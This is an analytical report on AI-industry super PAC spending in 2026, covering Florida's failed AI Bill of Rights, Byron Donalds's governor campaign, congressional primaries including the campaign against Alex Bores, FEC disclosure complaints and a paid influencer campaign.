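DeSantis wanted the legislature to pass what he called an AI Bill of Rights, most of which concerned chatbots and children. The Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes what the bill, SB 482, would have required. A child would need a parent's consent to open a companion chatbot account, and the parent would get some control over it. At the start of a conversation and at least once an hour afterward, chatbots would have to tell users they were not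 talking to a human. AI companies could not sell users' personal information unless they had removed identifying details or federal law allowed the sale.

The bill would also have let schools give children AI teaching tools before sixth grade only under staff supervision or for needs such as translation and disability support. It would have barred businesses from using an AI-generated likeness of someone in advertising without their consent.

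SB 482 had little in common with California's and New York's laws on frontier models. It would have required companies to change how they offered chatbots to the public, but it contained no rules on catastrophic risk. Adding an hourly reminder is easy, but getting parental consent is harder because a company must first work out which of its users are children.

The Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 on 4 March 2026. It died in the House nine days later without a vote, according to the legislative history in the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2025). DeSantis then added the proposal to a special session in April. The Senate passed it again, 37 to 1, but it died in a House subcommittee the next day, according to the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026).

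WUSF (2026) reported that House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, had argued since the regular session that AI regulation belonged at the federal level. In April he cited Trump's December 2025 executive order and told reporters, "This is bigger than just one state." He suggested that his successor as speaker, Sam Garrison, would take up the issue if Congress did not act.

The order was a weak reason to reject this bill, because it did not override any state law and Trump wanted the planned federal law to exempt child safety. Perez was also in a long feud with DeSantis. He rejected the governor's proposals on AI and vaccines within minutes of opening the special session, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. The feud probably mattered at least as much as Perez's views on federal power.

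Florida did pass a narrower law in 2026, meant to stop data centres from raising residents' utility bills.

### Donalds's position

Donalds told different audiences different things about AI. Insurance Journal reported that he endorsed a light federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires. He also said, privately and publicly, that states needed to protect children from AI.

These positions are compatible, since Congress could set one standard for AI developers and leave child safety to the states, much as Trump's order proposed. Donalds would then have to decide what to do with the parts of DeSantis's bill that were not about children, such as the limits on selling personal information.

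Donalds went further on 1 June, in remarks that Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026) described as a break with the president over who should regulate AI. "I understand what the president wants to accomplish, I really do," Donalds said (BizPac Review, 2026), but he added that getting good policy through Congress, especially the Senate, was very difficult. Opponents of preemption had made the same argument in 2025. The same day, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, whose president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

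Donalds made this break four months after the network pledged to support him, so the pledge had not secured his public agreement on the network's main issue. The network still kept praising him, perhaps because it trusted what he said in private or cared more about pleasing Trump.

His views on data centres also became more cautious. In the spring he said that Florida "should lead" on AI and indicated support for building more data centres. According to Brown (2026), in *Florida GOP lawmaker and governor candidate says AI data center legislation keeps*, he announced a bill in Congress in July that would make data centres find their own electricity and water instead of using public systems. Trump had already proposed something similar, so the bill was not a second break with him.

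### How much of the $5 million can be traced

On 4 March Leading the Future sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state political committee registered the month before. Its chair, Bill Furst, was the property appraiser of Sarasota County and had no obvious connection to the AI industry. The committee listed a Staples store in Tallahassee as its address. By April it had received no other money and had spent $2 million on ads for Donalds, according to WGCU's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls to support Byron Donalds* (2026).

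| | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's announced plan | $5 million | February 2026 |
| Transfer to American Mission Florida | $3 million | 4 March 2026 |
| American Mission Florida's spending on ads | $2 million | March 2026 |
| Leading the Future's ads for Donalds, as counted by the firm AdImpact | More than $2 million | By mid-August 2026 |

Reporters also found some of the ads in television stations' filings with the Federal Communications Commission. One Tampa station received about $63,000 to air 15-second ads from early March to early April, and a similar amount for 30-second ads. Leading the Future did not reply when reporters asked what had happened to the remaining money, according to Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026).

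AdImpact's August total is close to what the committee had already spent in March, which suggests the network bought few ads in between. The network could have spent the other $2 million or so of its pledge later in the campaign, but the transfer to American Mission Florida accounts for only $3 million.

Perez's stated objections to SB 482 and his feud with DeSantis are enough to explain the bill's defeat. The payment came on the day the Senate first passed the bill, which may suggest a connection, but Donalds had no vote in the state legislature, and the House had ignored the bill for weeks.

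### How Florida's rules differ from federal ones

Florida lets people and companies give limited amounts to a candidate's campaign, but federal law bans companies from giving to candidates for federal office. A Florida political committee, like a super PAC, can take unlimited sums and spend them on ads about candidates.

The larger difference is that a Florida candidate can have their own committee. Donalds's committee, Friends of Byron Donalds, had raised more than $11 million by the end of March 2025, while his campaign account, which was subject to contribution limits, had raised just over $500,000 (News4JAX, 2025). The federal ban on coordination prevents a candidate for Congress from running a super PAC this way.

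Leading the Future could therefore have given the whole $5 million to Donalds's own committee, as the investor Jeff Yass did in early 2025. By using a separate committee, the network kept control over the ads' content and timing.

Registering American Mission Florida with the state also made the money slightly harder to follow, because FEC reports show Leading the Future's $3 million transfer to the committee but not the ads it paid for. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told WGCU that moving money between committees was "a form of political money laundering" because it made donors harder to trace. In this case, the donors were still fairly easy to trace, because the Florida committee's only known donor was Leading the Future, whose own donors were public.

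### The reaction

DeSantis attacked the technology industry throughout the spring. An hour before the April session, he released a video that called technology billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and asked whether lawmakers would vote for them or the public. After Perez blocked the bill, DeSantis accused House Republicans of siding with a "Big Tech cartel". These attacks did not target Donalds for accepting the network's help.

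The AI super PAC's spending on Donalds, the frontrunner, also gave his Republican rivals an obvious reason to criticise him. Jacksonville Today reported that two of them accused him of being too supportive of data centres, which use a lot of water and electricity. Data centres were easier to attack than the $5 million because voters could picture one being built nearby, while the network's ads promoted Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI.

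Donalds answered the criticism in his own ad, promising that companies would not build data centres in Florida unless they protected residents and their household budgets. His campaign rejected the idea that outside spending could influence him. "Byron Donalds answers to no one but the people of Florida," his communications director, Gates McGavick, told Insurance Journal.

In mid-July Public First Action, the rival network's nonprofit, began supporting Donalds too, and spent more than $2 million on ads that praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. Chris Stewart, who runs the network's Republican super PAC, said Donalds had been "unequivocal" that states should have a role. Anthropic had donated to the nonprofit on the condition that the money not be used to influence elections. If Public First Action complied, other donors must have paid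 for any ads meant to elect Donalds.

Both networks were now advertising for Donalds, and each claimed that he agreed with it. Bela Sullivan of Issue One thought they were trying to outspend each other because "they agree money gets you in the room". That better explains the spending than a wish to change the result, since Donalds was far ahead in the primary by August. Because both networks had supported him, it was also harder for either to use the other's money against him.

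Data centres became a major issue in the general election. The Democratic nominee, David Jolly, a former Republican congressman, proposed a one-year moratorium on new ones. Donalds supported further construction but wanted local communities to decide and developers to pay the utility costs. This difference gave Leading the Future a reason to prefer Donalds, whatever his view on federal preemption.

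### The results

Donalds won the Republican primary on 18 August with 47.8% of the vote. Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins came second with 25.2%. On 3 November Donalds beat Jolly by 50.0% to 48.7%, a margin of about 105,000 votes out of more than eight million. Trump had carried Florida by 13 points in 2024, and DeSantis had won by 19 in 2022.

Trump endorsed Donalds before Donalds entered the race in February 2025, a year before the network announced its support. Donalds also had a large lead in polls before the first ad. The Republican firm Fabrizio, Lee & Associates surveyed the primary several times, so its results can be compared with each other without differences between pollsters.

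| | Donalds | Collins | Donalds's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll, early January 2026 | 45% | 6% | 39 points |
| Poll, late April 2026 | 54% | 7% | 47 points |
| Poll, mid-July 2026 | 53% | 10% | 43 points |
| Primary result, 18 August 2026 | 47.8% | 25.2% | 22.6 points |

Another pollster, Mason-Dixon, found a smaller lead in January, 37% to 7%, with about half of voters undecided.

Donalds gained nine points between January and April, and the network's ads ran during that period. The ads may have contributed, but undecided voters often move towards a well-known frontrunner as an election approaches, and two polls of this size could differ by nearly that much by chance. Donalds did not need the gain, because he was already 39 points ahead.

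Donalds's campaign and committee also held $65.8 million between them on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *Byron Donalds continues fundraising domination in Florida governor's race*). The $3 million that reached American Mission Florida was less than 5% of that. Yass alone had given $7.5 million by July (Yee, 2026, *The billionaire trying to reinvent Florida schools has a $7.5 million bet*). Collins had much less money, so the single $5 million contribution he received could have made more of a difference.

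Donalds won the general election by 1.3 points, so a small effect could have mattered. Jolly would have won if about 53,000 of Donalds's voters had chosen him instead. But the network bought most of its known ads in March, eight months before the vote, and they promoted Trump's endorsement, which had become less useful by autumn. *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026) reports that Jolly was calling Donalds "Donald Trump's guy", and that in September it emerged that Donalds had removed pictures of Trump from his campaign website. The ads probably didn't win Donalds the election, but the margin was too small to rule it out.

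The network more plausibly gained some goodwill from Trump and a hearing from the next governor, neither of which would show up in the election results. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that two weeks after the election, Garrison, the new House speaker, urged members to treat the dangers of AI with urgency after two years of deferring to Washington. The Senate had already passed DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights twice with almost no opposition. If the House now agrees to a similar bill, Donalds will have to sign or veto it after both AI networks paid for ads to help elect him.

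## The primaries of March to August 2026

Leading the Future spent most of its campaign money on candidates for Congress, though the Florida governor's race was an exception. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost, according to a CNBC tally republished by Rep. Lieu's office. The network opposed only one candidate, Alex Bores of New York, who also lost. It spent $8.2 million against him, more than it spent supporting its six most heavily funded primary candidates combined.

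### The candidates the network supported

Forecasters rarely rate primaries, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on whether an incumbent was running and how strong the other candidates were. The dollar amounts come from Citation Needed and, for Texas, The Texas Tribune.

| Candidate | Seat | Network's spending | Primary result | Competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th District | $747,000 | Won | Yes |
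| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas 8th District | $511,000 | Won | Yes |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | Texas 32nd District | $130,000 | Won | Yes |
| Tom Sell (R) | Texas 19th District | $579,000 | Won in a runoff | No, clear favourite |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd District | $1.4 million | Lost | Yes |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th District | $1.1 million | Won | Yes |
| Julia Letlow (R) | Louisiana, Senate | $1.2 million | Won | Yes |
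| Ben McAdams (D) | Utah 1st District | $1.1 million | Won | Yes |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York 15th District | $1.1 million | Won | Probably not, incumbent |
| Joseph Morelle (D) | New York 25th District | $1.0 million | Won | Probably not, incumbent |

The figures for Letlow, McAdams, Torres and Morelle cover the whole election cycle and may include spending on ads for the November election. The Texas figures only run through the spring, so the final totals could be higher.

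Texas voted first, on 3 March. Retirements and a new map had left several safe Republican seats open, and American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, concentrated on those. The money most plausibly mattered in Gober's race, where American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. It took much less risk with Sell, waiting until the runoff to spend. Sell had won 40% of the vote in the first round, more than double any rival's share. Yarbrough avoided a runoff because the second-placed candidate withdrew.

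Both networks also advertised before North Carolina's primaries, which were held the same day. None of Leading the Future's campaigns there was among its eight largest of the cycle. The rival network, Public First, supported Democratic Representative Valerie Foushee, who won.

In Illinois two weeks later, Leading the Future spent similar sums supporting two former members of Congress seeking to return, Jackson and Bean. Only Bean won. Letlow, a congresswoman endorsed by President Trump, was challenging Republican Senator Bill Cassidy. McAdams, another former congressman, was running in a new Democratic-leaning district around Salt Lake City.

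AI-aligned super PACs spent less on other races. Guardrails Alliance (2026) counted $687,000 for Clay Fuller, a Republican who won in Georgia, and $276,000 for Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat who won her primary. In Brooklyn, the network's Democratic super PAC, Think Big, spent $289,695 on Representative Yvette Clarke, by Citation Needed's count.

Six of the seven candidates the table marks as competitive won, and the network spent about $4.8 million on those six out of $6.2 million on all seven. That is a good record for races that were not all safe, though the network may have chosen candidates who were likely to win anyway. Brian Roberts, who studies government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that AI super PACs were supporting people who already agreed with them and that their strategy was "to elect kindred spirits."

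Incumbents such as Torres and Morelle rarely lose primaries, so the money for them probably had a different purpose. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, which studies money in politics, expected policymakers to at least listen to an industry that had spent heavily on one election and would probably do so again.

Public First's record looked much the same. By July it had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Its candidates sometimes agreed with Leading the Future's. Public First spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican, before the March vote. She told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national AI rules and would work to turn Trump's AI framework into law. Leading the Future could have supported her for those same positions. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat whom Public First also backed, wanted a federal framework that left state laws in place.

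### What the ads said

NBC News found that none of the first ads in Texas and North Carolina mentioned AI. The ad for Steinmann came fairly close, promising that she would "promote and advance American innovation" as well as support the police and make life more affordable. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries' ads in Illinois promised to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to the industries paying for them. An ad for Hoyle praised her for "standing up to big pharma", according to ArcaMax.

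The largest study of these ads is *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), from the investigative group Bellingcat. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for or against congressional and other midterm candidates. The ads come from Google's public archive of political ads, which identifies the advertiser, and cover January to 23 October. Koltai then used FEC filings to trace the super PACs' money to Leading the Future or Public First.

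Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which told Utah Democrats that McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which called Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First's super PACs appealed to both sides within a single state, with ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz aimed at Trump's supporters and ads for Allred aimed at Trump's opponents. None of the four ads mentioned AI. Koltai concluded that the networks' ads "often do not mention AI at all".

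"Often" is imprecise, and Google's archive excludes broadcast television and mail, on which both networks also spent money. But the pattern matches what reporters saw on television, and it makes sense given how unpopular AI and data centres were.

Leading the Future could afford contradictory messages because it wanted votes in Congress for a national standard, not to persuade the public. It could get those votes from both a Democrat who hated Trump and a Republican who adored him. Voters learned almost nothing about AI regulation, the issue for which the network had chosen their candidate, so Bean's and Gober's victories are weak evidence of what people in Illinois and Texas thought of it.

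### The campaign against Alex Bores

New York's 12th District covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. It is so Democratic that the primary on 23 June would almost certainly decide who replaced the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, represented part of the East Side in the State Assembly and had worked as an engineer at Palantir before entering politics. If elected to Congress, he wanted to write further rules for AI developers, chatbots and data centres.

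His opponents included Micah Lasher, an assemblyman from the West Side who had worked for Nadler and for former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was the best known of them at first. George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump, and the health care activist Nina Schwalbe were also running.

Think Big first ran an ad about state AI regulation, then accused Bores of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" through his work at Palantir, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. The second attack was much more promising in Manhattan, where few Democrats would reject a candidate for regulating AI companies but many might reject one for helping ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

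Bores used the attacks in his own campaign. He told NOTUS that for the network's backers, even $100 million was "just a [venture capital] investment", because control over AI could be worth trillions. His spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, cited the planned $10 million attack to explain why he was raising money outside the district. "The worst people in America are spending $10 million against Alex," she told City & State (2026). By March Bores was saying that the ads were helping him by making him better known.

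Public First entered the race in February, and its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, began with $450,000. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a spokesperson said that candidates who championed AI safeguards "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". Two smaller super PACs, Dream NYC and You Can Push Back, also supported Bores. The crypto investor Chris Larsen launched You Can Push Back, which had spent nearly $2 million by the day before the vote, according to Michigan Public.

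### How much each side spent

Spending grew so quickly near the end that totals only a few weeks apart look irreconcilable.

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores, all super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| May | $2.9 million | $4.2 million |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Whole campaign | $8.2 million | $18 million to $19 million |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) gives the February figures, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives those for early June. About half of Think Big's money and more than two-thirds of the money for Bores therefore came in roughly the last three weeks.

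Public First's own spending on Bores is less certain. Sledge calculated from FEC records that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Subtracting Think Big's $8.2 million leaves about $13.1 million for Public First. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, published in the week of the vote, put Public First's share at roughly $12 million. Reports filed afterwards could explain the difference.

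The $13 million figure is surprising because Jobs and Democracy's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists a running total of only $3.9 million on 10 June. To reach that figure, Public First would have had to spend about $9 million in the final two weeks. It had the money, because Jobs and Democracy received about $13 million from the rest of the network between April and June.

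If Sledge's total is correct, Public First can't have spent the $15 million on Bores that some accounts give, because adding Think Big's $8.2 million would make $23.2 million. Those accounts may have confused Public First's spending with the $15.4 million that Jobs and Democracy received from Public First's nonprofit and used in several races. Or they may have added spending by Dream NYC and You Can Push Back to Public First's own, since the three together would have spent around $15 million.

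Politico and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported total spending of $18 million or more on Bores's side, compared with Public First's $13 million. Those smaller groups, which had spent about $2.5 million by early June, explain only part of the difference. If the reported totals are right, at least another $2 million must have come from their later spending or from other groups. By either report's total, super PACs spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Think Big spent opposing him.

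### Micah Lasher's win

Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg came third with 10%, and Schwalbe and Conway finished in single digits, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

The network had defeated Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored it. Unlike Bores, Lasher also supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it would not be "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, and suggested that Lasher might do the industry more harm.

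The two leading candidates both favoured strict AI rules, so the result doesn't show that voters opposed such rules. It could still be evidence that attack ads work, since Think Big wanted Bores to lose and had little preference among his opponents.

### Whether the money beat Bores

City & State listed OpenAI among the winners on election night. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, took the opposite view. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

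Polls give some support to Calvin's account of how Bores rose, though less to his explanation.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman for Leading the Future, 22–24 February | 11% | 6% | 23% | About a third |
| GQR for George Conway, 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| Hart Research, March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| Emerson College, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
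| Result, 23 June | 35% | 39% | 10% | |

West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026) reports the two earliest polls, and GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) gives Lasher's share in the Conway poll. Both polls began more than two months after Think Big's first ads, so they don't measure Bores's support before the attacks. Despite the attacks, his support had risen by the spring, unless the pollsters' different methods account for the change. The network's own poll had him ahead of Lasher.

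Hart Research's *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) suggests why publicity might have helped Bores. He trailed Schlossberg among all voters, but among those familiar with all four main candidates he led Lasher by 38% to 24%, with Schlossberg on 16%. If voters tended to like Bores once they knew him, even hostile ads could have helped him. But people who can identify four candidates in March follow politics unusually closely, and other voters might not have reacted the same way.

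Lasher's rise was even steeper than Bores's, and it is easier to explain without AI money. He could well have won without any AI spending. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. Bloomberg endorsed him on 12 March and eventually contributed $10 million, more than Think Big spent on the race. Lasher also got a larger share of his donations from the district than any of his three main rivals did. A poll that AARP (2026) commissioned in late May and early June had him ahead of Bores by 32% to 21% among voters aged 50 and over, and older voters are more likely to vote in primaries.

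The late advertising had no obvious effect on the gap between Lasher and Bores. Emerson College Polling had Lasher two points ahead in mid-May, within the poll's 4.8-point margin of error, and he won by four. Between the poll and the primary, super PACs spent several million dollars more against Bores and well over $10 million more supporting him. The ads for and against Bores may have cancelled each other out, or most voters may have ignored both.

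Bores may still have lost the seat because of Think Big's ads. He would have won if just over 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to him, and either the $8.2 million of attacks on his work at Palantir or Bloomberg's $10 million could plausibly have moved that many. Testing the effect of the ads would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them, and no such comparison is public.

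Leading the Future's decision to attack Bores also brought him allies. Public First said it was supporting him in response to the attacks. If Leading the Future had ignored Bores, he would have avoided $8.2 million in hostile ads, but he probably would have gone without much of the $18 million spent on his behalf, along with the national attention. On balance, the network's involvement more likely helped him than hurt him, though not enough for him to win.

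### Whether the race made AI an issue

Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article. It did so among politicians and journalists, who treated a House primary in Manhattan as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic. Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, according to Rogelberg's article. But AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues, and the survey was not limited to New York, so it can't show how much of the rise was due to Bores.

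There is even less evidence that AI decided many votes in the district. The older voters in AARP's poll wanted a representative who would protect democracy, Social Security and affordable health care. Think Big's most memorable ads were about deportations. A voter who liked Bores because a group of technology billionaires disliked him may have been voting on AI in some sense, but that doesn't show the voter had a view on safety rules for AI developers.

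Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Public First did fail to elect the champion of AI regulation it wanted. But Carson had also wanted to show that a politician whom Leading the Future attacked would get help, and Bores got a lot of it.

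### What other politicians could learn from it

A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that the race would show every other politician "whether AI can be checked at all". By that standard, the network won. Earlier in the campaign, *The Influence Machine* reported, citing AI policy contacts in Washington, that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid positions in favour of AI safety. This account is third-hand, but a public threat would be expected to have that effect.

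Calvin told Politico that the network had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians didn't seem to fear much. He had an interest in encouraging that belief, since politicians who share it are more likely to support the laws he wants. But on the same night, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah Senate after campaigning against AI super PAC money.

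Leading the Future's own behaviour is better evidence. It did not celebrate the result, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto did not mention Bores in his response. He said the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Two days after Bores's primary, it announced $600,000 to support Jay Feely, a Republican in a competitive Arizona primary.

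By Citation Needed's count, the $8.2 million the network spent against Bores was all it spent opposing candidates in the cycle, though in October it still had enough cash for several more campaigns of that size. Perhaps it thought one example was enough. But a state legislator considering an AI bill that summer could see that the network had attacked only one candidate, prompted more than twice as much spending in his defence, and helped elect a co-sponsor of the same law.

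## Complaints about hidden payments and paid influencers

In April and May 2026, critics accused Leading the Future's network of concealing who made its ads, paying influencers who did not name their sponsor, and funding a news site written by AI. The network's FEC reports list the payments for the ads, and the dispute is about whether the law required more detail. The influencer campaign is well documented and was probably legal. Nobody has shown that the network paid for the news site.

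### The two Delaware companies

On 5 May, Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, the network's Republican and Democratic super PACs. Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, and the date, amount and purpose of each payment. The complaint alleges that the two super PACs named only middlemen.

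| | American Mission | Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC registered | 20 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Company it paid | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | Lantern Production Consultants LLC |
| Company formed in Delaware | 30 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
| Company's address | Mail centre in Reno, Nevada | Mailbox rental shop in Sparks, Nevada |
| Payments by late April 2026 | $4.15 million | $6.50 million |
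| Share of the super PAC's spending | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Payments by late October 2026 | $17.4 million | $21.3 million |

Campaign Legal Center gives American Mission's share as 94.4%, but that figure counts only payments for ads. Adding the $29,879 that Summit Ridge received for websites, consulting and other overheads raises the share to 95.1%. Together the two companies had received $10.7 million by late April.

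Neither company had a website, and Campaign Legal Center found no clients for either outside the network. Summit Ridge's only other client was American Mission Florida, the state committee that ran ads for Byron Donalds.

The October figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article, which put the total at more than $30 million. The two amounts add up to $38.7 million. According to the same summary, these payments were most of the network's 2026 expenses.

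### What the payments may hide

The public can still see who funded the super PACs and which candidates they supported, but the FEC reports don't reveal who filmed the ads, conducted the polls or sent the text messages.

Those names matter mainly because sharing a consultant with a candidate's campaign can lead to illegal coordination. Journalists and opponents can often spot a shared consultant by comparing the super PAC's reports with the candidate's, but not when the super PAC lists only Lantern or Summit Ridge. The complaint does not accuse either super PAC of coordinating with a campaign.

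The reports also do not show whether any of the money went to firms connected to the network's leaders, such as Targeted Victory, the consulting firm that Zac Moffatt founded. Campaign Legal Center does not allege that any did, and hiring such a firm would be legal.

Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two reasons a vendor might want to stay hidden. Working for a group that opposes AI regulation could bring bad publicity, and consultants who usually work for one party could anger its politicians by joining a network that helps both. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the organisation, told Sledge only that this was "possible". The network may also have wanted to keep rivals from learning which pollsters and ad makers it used.

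Lantern almost certainly hired other firms, since it was only a few months old and had one client. By late April, Think Big had paid it about $600,000 for polling and another $600,000 for texting services. Think Big also paid it for research, direct mail, cable ads and management consulting, and made one payment of $13,500 with no stated purpose. Subcontracting is legal, and committees often don't have to disclose it.

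### The legal defence

In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that a committee did not have to list the payments its media firm made to others while carrying out its contract. Otherwise a campaign might have to report every camera crew its advertising agency hired.

The FEC relied on the facts that Mondale's media firm shared no staff with the campaign, had negotiated their contract as an independent business, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail this test because they served only the network and were too dependent on it to bargain independently.

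The complaint's main weakness is that Campaign Legal Center does not know who owns or runs the companies. The group calls their shared registration date and similar addresses "strong circumstantial evidence" that people in the network helped create them. That seems likely, since two unrelated companies are unlikely to have started on the same day to serve sister super PACs. But registering in Delaware and renting a mailbox are both legal and common.

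In earlier cases, the FEC had stronger evidence about the middleman. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm to hide the phone-bank company's connection to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. The FEC settled both cases. It also found probable cause against Steve Stockman's congressional campaign, which had paid its vendors through a company that a campaign official had started.

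The most useful precedent for the network is a complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Campaign Legal Center (2022) alleged that Trump's committees had concealed the final recipients of more than $750 million by paying two firms connected to the campaign. The FEC dismissed it. Three commissioners wrote that a committee had to report a subcontractor only if the company it paid was "merely a conduit for the intended recipient of the funds". They also thought the rules were uncertain, partly because Campaign Legal Center had asked the FEC to expand them. The organisation replies that it wanted the rules to cover additional situations, not to establish a duty that already existed. It challenged the dismissal in court and said in its May 2026 complaint that the case was ongoing.

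Under the three commissioners' view, the network's case would depend on what the companies did. If Lantern planned the polling and chose the pollster, Think Big could defend listing only Lantern, even if Lantern had no other clients. If Think Big chose the pollster and Lantern just forwarded the money, Think Big would probably lose under either test.

Many of Think Big's payments to Lantern were a round sum plus $25, such as $20,025 for strategy consulting and $170,025 for polling. It also paid $25 separately for a "payment processing fee". American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge include similar amounts. The pattern is slight evidence that Lantern and Summit Ridge were passing on other firms' bills and adding a bank charge, though an ordinary contractor could also bill a client this way.

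Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment, but it had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against the Texas congressional candidate Brandon Herrera and Lead Left, a super PAC that spent in Democratic primaries.

### An agency that could not investigate

The FEC had been without a quorum for a year when Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint. In an April court notice, the FEC (2026) said it could not even authorise its lawyers to defend it against a lawsuit. It therefore had no power to investigate the complaint before the election.

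By early December, a Senate committee had advanced two Republican nominees, who would join the two remaining Democrats and restore the FEC's quorum (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Greenwood expected the full Senate to confirm them on 7 December (2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

Opening an investigation takes four votes, so all four commissioners of a restored FEC would have to agree. They would need to find only "reason to believe" that someone broke the law, which is not a finding of guilt. The agency also has a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The payments to Summit Ridge and Lantern began in December 2025, so the FEC has until late 2030 to seek penalties over them and may deal with older cases first.

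### The influencer campaign

On 1 May 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. The reporter, Taylor Lorenz, learned of the campaign through an invitation to take part from SM4, the marketing agency running it. Several other influencers confirmed receiving similar offers, according to excerpts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

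Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted influencers to mention "why beating China is so important". The sample text began "I just learned" and warned that China could take American jobs and get personal data from the speaker and their children. It ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

The campaign first approached left-leaning women who posted about family and lifestyle. A briefing document then proposed adding left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who posted about lifestyle. The audience made sense for a network that needed Democratic votes in Congress for a national AI standard. Concern about children's data might appeal to people who would ignore an ad about a "patchwork" of state laws.

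WIRED found two posts from early April by influencers who wrote about family life, one of whom had 412,000 followers on Instagram. Both posts praised American AI development, and neither quoted passage mentions China. The Tech Oversight Project called them "undisclosed influencer ads", which is only partly right, because the influencers labelled the posts as ads but did not say that Build American AI was behind them.

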